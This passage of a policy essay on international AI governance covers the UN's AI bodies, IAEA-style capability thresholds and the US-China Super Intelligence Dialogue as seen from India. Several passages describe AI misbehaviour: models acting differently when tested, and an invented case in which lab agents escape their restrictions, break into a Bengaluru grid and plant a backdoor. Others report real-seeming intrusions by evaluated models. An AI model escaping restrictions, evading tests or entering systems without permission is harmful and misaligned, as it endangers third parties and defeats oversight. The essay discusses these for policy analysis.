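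Governments had made similar complaints a year earlier. At a Security Council debate, Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism", and Sierra Leone's foreign minister compared AI to past technologies that had harmed Africa, as CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* reports. Pakistan's defence minister said AI must not become a tool of coercion or a "technological monopoly", according to Dawn's *Pakistan calls for AI to be regulated under UN charter*.

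Interest in AI had grown, however. Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, who chaired the 2026 General Assembly debate, said that 128 delegations had spoken about AI; four years earlier, five had. He added that many of them asked who designs AI, who benefits and who bears the risks. The count shows that most governments now care about AI, but they may not share the Nordic leaders' worry about losing control of it. A country can want a larger share of the technology without having a view on whether anyone should limit it.

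The two aims can also conflict. Delangue told the Council that Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because comparable American tools had more restrictions. Hugging Face would have had a harder time if every model had been as restricted as the American ones. Governments that rely on open models will want to know whether a testing regime would keep such tools available to them. The signatories wrote that stronger oversight should not widen the gap in access to AI's benefits, but they did not say how to avoid that.

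The American delegate, Michael Kratsios, argued that governments cannot govern technology they do not understand. He wanted the UN to help countries build their own expertise by sharing good practice, and opposed a global regulatory scheme. Many developing countries want that expertise too, but it would give them no say over what American laboratories build, which was Wagner's complaint.

### The UN's panel and its dialogue

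The General Assembly had already created two AI bodies in 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence, and governments discuss it at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. This resembles the arrangement for climate change, in which scientists report and governments negotiate. Secretary-General António Guterres made the same comparison in September, when he said developing countries should have an equal voice on both subjects.

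The panel warned on the day of the call that existing safeguards were "unravelling". Its co-chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, told the Security Council that "the dangers are real and imminent". For a country without an intelligence service that can follow American laboratories, such a panel is one of the few sources of advice that neither superpower controls. But the panel can use only what companies publish or choose to share. Guterres asked laboratory experts to engage with it, but they could decline. If a company were using an unreleased system to design its successor, the panel might be the last to learn of it.

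The dialogue has the advantage of including every UN member, so India and Kenya can speak there without signing anything. It cannot make rules or send inspectors. The institution that Stubb and Støre want would need these powers, which both bodies lack.

### How an AI agency might set thresholds

Stubb would like a body like the IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency, within the UN. But he wants to leave the options open so that nobody rejects the idea just because the UN would run it, according to DC News' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. The call contains no design for this body, so the best guide is how the IAEA works.

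The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it cannot rule out that a state could make a bomb. A state without nuclear weapons declares its nuclear material and facilities. Inspectors weigh the material, seal containers, install cameras and take samples. They aim to detect the loss of a significant quantity of separated plutonium within about a month. If they find a violation, the agency's board of 35 governments can report the state to the Security Council.

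An AI agency could monitor computing power much as nuclear inspectors monitor plutonium. MIRI's draft treaty takes this approach by limiting the computing power used in training runs. A major advantage of such a limit is that developers know before they start training whether they will exceed it. The agency would keep a register of advanced chips, visit large data centres, and compare their electricity use with what the operators had declared.

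The signatories chose capability thresholds, which depend on what a model can do. The agency would pick a dangerous ability, agree on a test, set a score, and convene governments when a model reached that score. The British and American tests of Kimi K3 illustrate how this might work. In their simulated attack, the best American models got past step 28 on average and Kimi K3 reached step 17. With a threshold of 25, the agency would have convened governments over the American models but not the Chinese one. With a threshold of 15, it would have convened them over both. The eight-kilogram threshold follows from the physics of a bomb, but the step at which a hacking model becomes an international emergency is a matter of judgement, and Washington and Beijing would each argue for the number that suited it.

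The call mentions only the meeting, so governments would also have to decide what happens there. A model that crosses a threshold might trigger a duty to report, extra inspections, or a halt to further training.

### Where the nuclear model fails

A capability test needs at least a partly trained model. The call's first demand is for testing before deployment, but a company could use a model inside its own laboratory for months before deploying it. An agency that waited for a model's release could therefore miss an intelligence explosion. It would need access during training, as MIRI's draft envisages.

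Tests can also give wrong results, because evaluators may not know the best way to draw out an ability, or a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Computation is easier to measure, but thresholds based on it go out of date because the computation needed for a given ability, unlike the plutonium needed for a bomb, falls as algorithms improve. If it halved every year, then after about three years and four months a developer could do with 10²⁵ operations what had once taken 10²⁶.

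Another reason chips are harder to monitor than reactors is that the same processors can run an existing model for customers or train a new one, and the building looks the same from outside. To tell the difference, inspectors would need to see logs and some of the software, which companies guard as trade secrets and governments may soon guard as military secrets. Inspectors might recover missing plutonium, but recovering a stolen model may not help because it can be copied many times within a day.

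The IAEA is also slow. The world learned of Iran's secret enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002. The agency's board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, and the Council imposed its first sanctions that December, more than four years after the discovery. AI developers would release several generations of models during a procedure that slow.

The hardest problem is whom the agency would inspect. Nuclear inspections fall mainly on weaker states, since the five recognised nuclear powers open only the sites they choose. An AI agency would instead have to inspect mainly the United States and China, because the frontier systems are there. Inspecting every data centre in Kenya would reveal nothing about those systems. Neither the US nor the Chinese government would have to let inspectors in, and Trump has rejected the whole idea. Either government could also veto any penalty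 in the Security Council.

This reversal should appeal to India, which objected to nuclear inspections that applied only to the weaker side. India's record also suggests that it helps to join early. It was one of the twelve countries that negotiated the IAEA's statute in the 1950s, and it has held a seat on the agency's board from the beginning even though it never signed the NPT. If governments start to draft an AI institution, India would lose more by joining the negotiations late than by signing a text that commits it only to explore the idea.

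An agency without inspectors in California or Beijing could still be of some use. It could test released models, collect incident reports, and alert all its members at the same time when a public model gained a dangerous capability. Such a warning would help a bank in Dhaka defend itself, but the agency would not be able to tell Bangladesh that a secret programme was about to win the race.

### What the signatories could withhold

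A request from 20 countries will probably not be enough to make Washington accept inspection. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* records a discussion in which Eileen Donahoe described the problem as how countries can influence AI safety when they do not control where frontier AI comes from. Such countries would need something they could withhold or a rule they could enforce themselves.

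The most obvious candidate is access to their markets. In *Statement*, for the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) urges every country to license AI companies, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, halt work on self-improving AI, and shut out companies that do not meet basic safety requirements. Matthias Spielkamp of the Berlin group AlgorithmWatch also thinks governments should act now. He told cash.ch (*Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*) that a worldwide agreement would take years while the companies carried on. He would enforce existing European law and laws against hacking, and he believes prison sentences or fines in the billions would soon end the irresponsible behaviour.

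The European Union comes closest to being able to do this. Its AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of a model provider's worldwide turnover, so a company with $60 billion in annual revenue could owe $1.8 billion. That is enough to make a company write better safety reports, but probably not to stop one that believes it is a year from superintelligence, and even less likely to stop a government that believes the same. Kenya cannot make a comparable threat. If it blocked a model by itself, it would hurt Kenyan programmers and hardly affect the company.

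A joint ban would be stronger, but the 20 countries behind the call are too small a group to trigger penalties under the coalition proposed by Amadori and colleagues, which requires members to have 20 per cent of both world output and world population. With the whole of the EU, they would have about 25 per cent of output but only 9 per cent of population. If India joined the original 20 instead, they would have about 24 per cent of population and 19 per cent of output, just below the threshold. This is only a comparison, since none of the signatories promised to join a trade war. But it shows how much such a group lacks without India or several other large developing countries.

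The signatories' strongest physical leverage is over chipmaking, but the Global South holds little of it. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the German company Zeiss supplies their optics. If the Netherlands and Germany stopped exports, Taiwan's factories would struggle to expand and Nvidia would eventually run short of chips. Chips already in data centres would keep working, so the effect would build over years. ASML also needs American parts, which gives Washington an easy way to retaliate.

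Minerals give the countries that export them less leverage than they appear to. South Africa mines most of the world's platinum, Kazakhstan mines about two-fifths of its uranium, and Australia is the largest producer of lithium. But AI hardware needs small amounts of these materials compared with cars or power stations, and a rich buyer can stockpile them. An embargo would hurt South African miners within weeks, but would affect American laboratories much later, if at all.

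Energy and data-centre sites give governments more leverage, because companies already have to ask them for land and a grid connection. Norway, Iceland and Canada have plentiful hydropower, and the UAE and Kazakhstan are already courting AI companies. They could all require independent testing of any model trained on their territory. If only Norway did so, a company could go to Abu Dhabi, but it would have fewer alternatives if the signatories agreed on the same condition. India could apply the condition to the large data centres that Microsoft and Google are building there. Companies could still train their most sensitive models in the United States, so this would work best for computing that they cannot fit there.

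Talent is nearly impossible to withhold. Indian and Canadian researchers in California chose to go there, and a democracy cannot easily order them back. A government can offer them good jobs at home, but that takes money and years. Few of them would leave a frontier laboratory for a testing institute in Nairobi.

The Global South's remaining source of influence is its many votes at the UN. Bahrain, Denmark and Latvia had seats on the Security Council when they signed the call, but none of the five permanent members signed it. No country has a veto in the General Assembly, but the 20 signatories are only about a tenth of its 193 members. Stubb and Støre therefore need African, Asian and Latin American governments if they want the UN to create an institution. Those governments could ask for something in exchange, such as regional testing centres, a share of the seats on the institution's board,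 or subsidised access to the models it approves. The Assembly could then set up a body to run tests and convene states even if Trump objected, but it could not force an American company to give that body access.

### The follow-up by December 2026

On 28 October, Norway and Finland held an online meeting about the call. Leaders from 31 countries took part, according to the Norwegian government, cited in Calea Europeană's *Dan Neculăescu* (2026). Romania's foreign minister attended, though his country was not among the first signatories, and offered to share its experience in thematic groups. He was most concerned about cyber threats and disinformation. The attendance suggests growing interest, but it does not establish that endorsements rose to 31.

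France had not signed the September call, but on 9 November President Macron gathered governments and companies for his own appeal. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, promised to disclose known risks and build in ways to interrupt their models. Evaluations are to cover both loss of control and malicious use, and the less sensitive results are to go into a public directory. The announcement gave no timetable or penalties, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacks teeth (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). The companies had in effect volunteered to do some of what the September signatories wanted to make mandatory. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that countries could supervise models in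 different ways.

Three days later, British and Norwegian ministers agreed to explore closer cooperation between their AI institutes on testing and security. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* also covers shared computing infrastructure and AI for defence. The agreement is the most practical result of the autumn, but it links two rich countries that already had experts. Kenya and South Africa, which have more need of trusted evaluation, signed a call that promised it to every region.

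Pakistan's ambassador, Syed Haider Shah, made a narrower call at a Security Council debate on 24 November. He said that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons and that AI must never target nuclear command systems, as Anews' *Nuclear weapons must remain under human control* (2026) reported. Two promises close to these would do the most to calm a nuclear crisis in South Asia. The speech does not bind Pakistan's generals, but it gives India an opening to propose an agreement on command networks, which would not need American or Chinese consent.

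In September 2025, more than 200 prominent figures, including ten Nobel laureates and senior staff from the leading laboratories, asked governments to agree on international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, according to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025). The texts of September and November 2026 contain no such agreement.

The next attempt may move to a smaller forum. Støre thinks the G7 and G20 could handle the subject with more focus than the UN, and Britain plans to put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027. A rival proposal came out of the G7 summit in June, five days after Washington cut off foreign access to Anthropic's best models. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) describes Altman's idea of an international forum, potentially led by the United States,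 that would set standards for advanced models. Washington would be much more likely to join a body it led, but the United States, whose companies have the most to lose from a strict threshold, would then have the most influence over where to set it.

The choice of forum also determines which developing countries take part. India, Kenya and Brazil were partner countries at the June summit, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide*, but only because France had invited them. India, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa have their own seats in the G20. Kenya, which signed the call when India did not, would have to rely on the African Union to represent it there.

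## The US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue and the fear of joint rule

In the same week that the Nordic leaders published their call, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping set up an arrangement on AI that includes only their two countries. Countries outside the race have good reason to want the two powers to talk, because a superpower war or an uncontrolled superintelligence would harm them too. But the two could also settle matters without consulting anyone else. Indian writers call the extreme version of this a condominium, or "G2", meaning joint rule by two powers over matters that affect everyone.

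### From Beijing to Washington

Presidents Biden and Xi opened a channel on AI at Woodside, California, in November 2023. According to Raja Mohan, its most concrete result was the Lima statement on nuclear weapons a year later. He describes AI diplomacy under Trump as more transactional and tied to disputes over chips, tariffs and rare earths.

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, announced on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to hold talks between their governments on AI. Raja Mohan notes that no formal arrangement followed. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) presented the visit as a success for American workers, farmers and industry. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*,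 compared the two governments' texts and found that both promised stability but meant different things by it.

The talks took four months to arrange. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described them as the first AI dialogue between the two countries under Trump. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September for about eight hours, according to *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), a column in the Indian newspaper The Tribune. Washington proposed a channel for reporting AI incidents that affect national security. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the discussion was part of trade and economic consultations. When trade negotiators handle AI safety, either side could be tempted to withhold a warning during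 a tariff dispute.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House recorded the results in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes its passage on AI. According to the passage, the two countries established a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, promised to hold the next exchange by November, and agreed to set up a channel for incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

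### Where the two accounts differ

The White House reported that the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Trump thinks the word "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. In its list of outcomes, China calls the two countries' talks a dialogue on artificial intelligence. A Chinese spokesperson said Beijing respected the American wording, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, but Beijing kept using its own.

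The Tribune's columnist takes the new name as a sign that both governments now see frontier AI as a matter of strategic stability, closer to nuclear command than to trade in software. The name is weak evidence, because Trump wants all American documents to use it for AI in general and China does not use it. Bessent's list of possible topics is better evidence. According to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026), it includes uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups.

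The accounts also disagree about military crisis communication. A former Indian ambassador to China, writing in The Indian Express, found that China's list included a memorandum on it and the American list did not. The political scientist Amitabh Mattoo adds in Business Standard's *The G2 illusion* (2026) that the two governments could not agree on whether they had discussed it.

The two leaders also attached different importance to the subject. Before the summit Trump wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is". Afterwards he told reporters that the two sides had talked about it at length and that China wanted to stop America's progress because America was far ahead, but also that they had not spent much time on it. Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control. On 28 September Guo called the dialogue an "important pathway" and said that China also wanted the UN to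 have a central role in governing AI. Beijing risks little by saying this while Washington opposes any such role, but developing countries can quote the statement back to China later.

### What happened in November

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent set out his expectations for the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. He wanted the two countries to share the best ways to test advanced models before release and keep human judgement in command. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that China's public summary did not list this work. Neither government had explained who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident, or what should happen after an alert.

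Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. At the summit, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against security risks. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), the Chinese account of their meeting describes no specific safety mechanism. It is unclear whether officials held a separate session of the dialogue that month, or whether the leaders' conversation was the promised exchange.

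The AI dialogue has moved more slowly than the Board of Trade that the same leaders set up. They chartered the board in May and put it into operation in September, and it held its first meeting by video on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The board's first task is to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction. The AI dialogue also dates from May, at least in China's account, but six months later it had no published agenda that both sides accepted. Tariffs are an easier subject because they are well defined and both governments have long experience of bargaining over them. Even so, the slow progress on AI suggests that incident reporting was not urgent for either leader.

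Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department had announced new licensing rules to stop Chinese companies using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rules cover shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies headquartered in America. A Brazilian cloud company may therefore have to wait for a licence that Microsoft's data centre in Brazil does not need. The United States, acting alone, made these rules for developing countries as part of its contest with China, and Beijing threatened countermeasures.

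The leaders also met Russia's President Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen. EconoTimes reports that the summit ended with a pledge to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks but no new arms-control agreement. India has nuclear weapons and disputed borders with two nuclear powers, but it does not belong to APEC and was not part of the meeting.

### Whether India should fear a G2

Raja Mohan wrote shortly before the September summit that New Delhi should welcome any agreement between the two powers that makes AI less dangerous. He thinks governments in a crisis first need to establish what has happened, whether it was deliberate and who was responsible, which they can do without agreeing on the wider future of the technology. He worries that a dialogue that begins with stability between two countries could later turn into an attempt to set rules for all the others, and into technology controls that discriminate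 against them. But he expects the powers' rivalry and competition for markets to limit how far they would collude.

The column in The Tribune makes the same two points in almost the same words, so it should not count as a separate opinion. It also recommends that India use its leverage now to influence the definitions of an "incident" and a "capability threshold", before Washington and Beijing settle them and present them to the world.

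The former ambassador calls the danger a "G2 overlay". He recommends that India welcome steps that reduce risk, insist that rules on frontier AI be negotiated multilaterally, and seek a place in the arrangements for reporting incidents. He does not expect the two powers to agree on much, because neither wants to slow frontier AI development. Trump dismisses the case for a slowdown as a hoax. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to pace itself, the Chinese newspaper Global Times described his essay as a "Cold War script", in which America uses restrictions on China to widen its lead and then negotiates a joint slowdown from a position of strength. The head of China's security ministry puts AI's effect on political security first among the technology's dangers, which the ambassador reads as a concern for the Party's own rule. Governments with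 such different fears would struggle to agree on rules for other countries.

Mattoo goes further and calls a G2 "a chimera, a mirage". To run Asia together, he argues, the United States and China would need similar goals, a willingness to give each other spheres of influence, and other countries that were ready to follow them. None of these exists. China wants to change much of the order in Asia, while the United States wants to keep it, and Japan, India, Indonesia and Vietnam would all resist joint rule. In September, Xi asked Trump to "oppose" Taiwanese independence, but Trump did not commit to doing so.

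This is persuasive about Asia but less so about AI. The United States and the Soviet Union did not meet Mattoo's conditions in the 1960s either, yet they agreed on a Non-Proliferation Treaty that bound other countries more tightly than themselves. They needed only a shared interest in keeping nuclear weapons from other countries. A similar rule today would most likely cover powerful open-weight models, because both governments would like to keep cyber and biological weapons away from terrorists. India might support such a rule because of its history of terrorist attacks, but its companies could lose free models they rely on. For now, China has too much to gain from spreading those models to agree to such a rule.

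Nuclear history suggests that agreements between the leading powers don't always hurt other countries. In June 1963 Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline. In July they and Britain took less than two weeks to negotiate a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, after years of stalled talks in larger groups. They opened the treaty to everyone, and India signed it within days. The ban restrained the countries that negotiated it as well as latecomers, while the Non-Proliferation Treaty five years later gave its authors a permanent privilege. India could judge whatever comes out of the AI dialogue by whether it restrains the United States and China as well as everyone else.

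### The price of small bargains

Mattoo fears a series of small deals between Washington and Beijing, each reasonable in itself, that together erode the interests of America's partners. India has spent 20 years building its relationship with the United States, and he thinks Washington now treats it almost as an antagonist, imposing tariffs on it while embracing Pakistan.

Chip sales show how this could happen in AI. Trump told Fox News in November that he might let China buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. He could present the sale as good for American business and harmless to America's lead. Even if neither government intended to harm India or considered it, the sale would strengthen China's AI industry and the army India faces across the disputed border.

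Closer relations could also lower India's value to Washington as a counterweight to China, but the evidence from November so far points the other way. The United States and India signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive technology on 15 November, the new chip rules came the next day, and Trump and Xi embraced in Shenzhen on the 19th. Washington was organising against China while it improved relations with Xi. India might lose if Washington had to choose between the two, but it has not had to yet. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expect the chip curbs, an unfinished tariff deal and politics in Washington to test the improvement in relations.

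These bargains would affect other developing countries in different ways. In Shenzhen, Trump said he would ask Xi to "do more for our farmers". Brazil is China's largest supplier of soybeans, so any extra American cargo may replace a Brazilian one. China also promised to buy at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in each of 2027 and 2028, and Indonesia is its main foreign coal supplier. Kenya sells little that America could replace and has no border with China, so it has less to fear from such deals than India does. It might gain from calmer US-China relations if the two powers stopped pressing it to choose between their technologies.

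### An attack that reaches India

The following example is invented, but CERT-In has already reported AI agents breaking into Indian companies' data. On a Monday, a group of AI agents gets past its restrictions during a test at a laboratory in California. By Tuesday the agents have entered the network of an electricity control centre in Bengaluru, copied its passwords and left behind a program that lets them return. The company notices on Thursday.

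Nobody can issue a warning until the company works out what its agents did. Once it tells the US government, officials can decide whether to use the channel to Beijing. They probably would not, because Washington proposed the channel for incidents with national-security consequences, and a break-in in Bengaluru has few for either the United States or China. But if the agents had passed through a server in Shenzhen on the way, Washington might well alert Beijing so that nobody there mistook the agents for American spies. China could then learn about a weakness in an Indian power network before India did.

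New Delhi would depend on Washington's goodwill. The American and Indian cybersecurity agencies have had an information-sharing agreement since 2011, and Washington could use it the same day, but the new channel does not require it to. Since 2022, Indian rules have required organisations in India to report serious cyber incidents to CERT-In within six hours of noticing them, but this does not help if the engineers in Bengaluru don't notice the incident.

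An incident that began in a Chinese laboratory would be more dangerous. In 2021 security researchers reported that hackers linked to China had targeted India's power grid during the 2020 border crisis. An Indian official who found Chinese AI agents in the grid during another crisis would naturally suspect the Chinese army. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria, Washington or Beijing could misread a technical accident as an attack by the other. The same mistake between New Delhi and Beijing could be just as serious, and the US-China channel does nothing to prevent it.

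Australia's experience suggests how long the wait could be. In June, an OpenAI model entered a government website, Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, and the disclosure came about three months later. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had opened records tied to individual patients, so the harm may have been small. But Australia waited this long despite being a treaty ally of the United States and sharing intelligence with it, and India has no comparable claim to an early warning. The new channel would not have helped Australia, because it connects only Washington and Beijing.

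An inclusive arrangement could borrow from the convention on early notification adopted after the Chernobyl accident. A country where a nuclear accident happens must promptly notify, directly or through the IAEA, any country the radiation may reach. The United States, China and India are all parties to the convention. For AI, a similar duty could apply whenever a laboratory's system enters a computer in another country without permission. The laboratory would tell its own government, which would have a day to tell the affected country.

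| Where the attack starts | Who would hear now | Who would hear under an inclusive arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| American laboratory | The US government, if the company tells it. Beijing, if Washington thinks the two powers' security is at stake. New Delhi, if Washington or the company chooses. | New Delhi within a day of the US government learning of it. Other members after the repair. |
| Chinese laboratory | The Chinese government, and perhaps Washington. New Delhi, if either chooses. | New Delhi within a day of the Chinese government learning of it. Other members after the repair. |
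| Unknown | Only whoever finds the intrusion. | India could ask each member to check its own laboratories and reply by a deadline. |

The reporting threshold matters as much as the list of members. The Medicare case would probably not qualify if governments had to report only incidents that threatened national security, but it clearly would if they had to report any unauthorised entry into a foreign government's computers. A very low threshold would send CERT-In too many trivial reports, but a rule limited to government systems, power, banking, hospitals and telephone networks would be manageable.

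Under an arrangement of this kind, governments cannot share what a company has not noticed or has decided to hide. Radiation from Chernobyl set off alarms at a Swedish power station two days after the accident, before Moscow had admitted anything, but a careful AI agent leaves no such trace. Countries would therefore need the United States and China, the two governments that matter most, to pass laws requiring laboratories to monitor their own systems and report what they find.

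### Speed against exclusion

A direct line between the US and Chinese governments has advantages. The two governments have only each other to convince, so they should agree on definitions sooner than dozens of countries could. They can also share details that neither would show a larger group. Every alert describes a weakness that someone else could exploit, and it is more likely to leak if more governments receive it. If a laboratory in either country lost control of its most capable system, or seemed to be attacking the other country, the two leaders would have minutes or hours to respond and would not want to spend them assembling a committee. India and Kenya would benefit from a call between the two leaders as much as any other country, even though they could not listen to it.

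The Tribune's columnist compares the arrangement with the Cold War hotline and finds it lacking, because both sides in 1963 knew what a nuclear incident looked like. The US and China have so far made little use of the advantage of having only two parties at the table. Biden and Xi took a year to agree on one sentence about nuclear weapons, and Trump and Xi have not published a definition of an incident. Dozens of countries took part in the Chernobyl convention, which was adopted five months after the accident. Governments acted quickly because the disaster had frightened them, and no one should rely on that happening for AI, but the number of countries clearly did not determine the speed.

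Exclusion also makes countries less safe. A country under attack can disconnect a power station, change its passwords and preserve the evidence only if it knows about the attack. The known victims of 2026 include an Australian government service and Indian companies, and the present channel would not warn any of these. Kenya would benefit even more from a warning than India because it has fewer specialists who could find an intrusion on their own.

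The worry about leaks is easier to address than it looks. Software companies routinely handle it by telling the people who can repair a flaw first and publishing the details later. An AI notification system could do the same, sending technical information immediately to the affected country and a summary to everyone else after the repair. The two powers could keep their private line for emergencies between them.

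Sharing test methods would be simpler still. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests that the United States and China begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. Most of what is safe to show a rival should also be safe to publish, and a testing institute in Nairobi or New Delhi could then use it right away.

Without waiting for an invitation to the dialogue, India could ask Washington for a duty to notify through the Pax Silica working group on security. It could make the same request to Beijing, since the Indian and Chinese armies already have telephone lines between local commanders on the border. In return, India could offer CERT-In's records of intrusions, which would help American and Chinese laboratories find out what their own agents had done. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. India and Brazil have seats there,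 which they did not have in Shenzhen, and could ask both leaders for a one-sentence promise to notify any country whose systems their laboratories' AI has entered.
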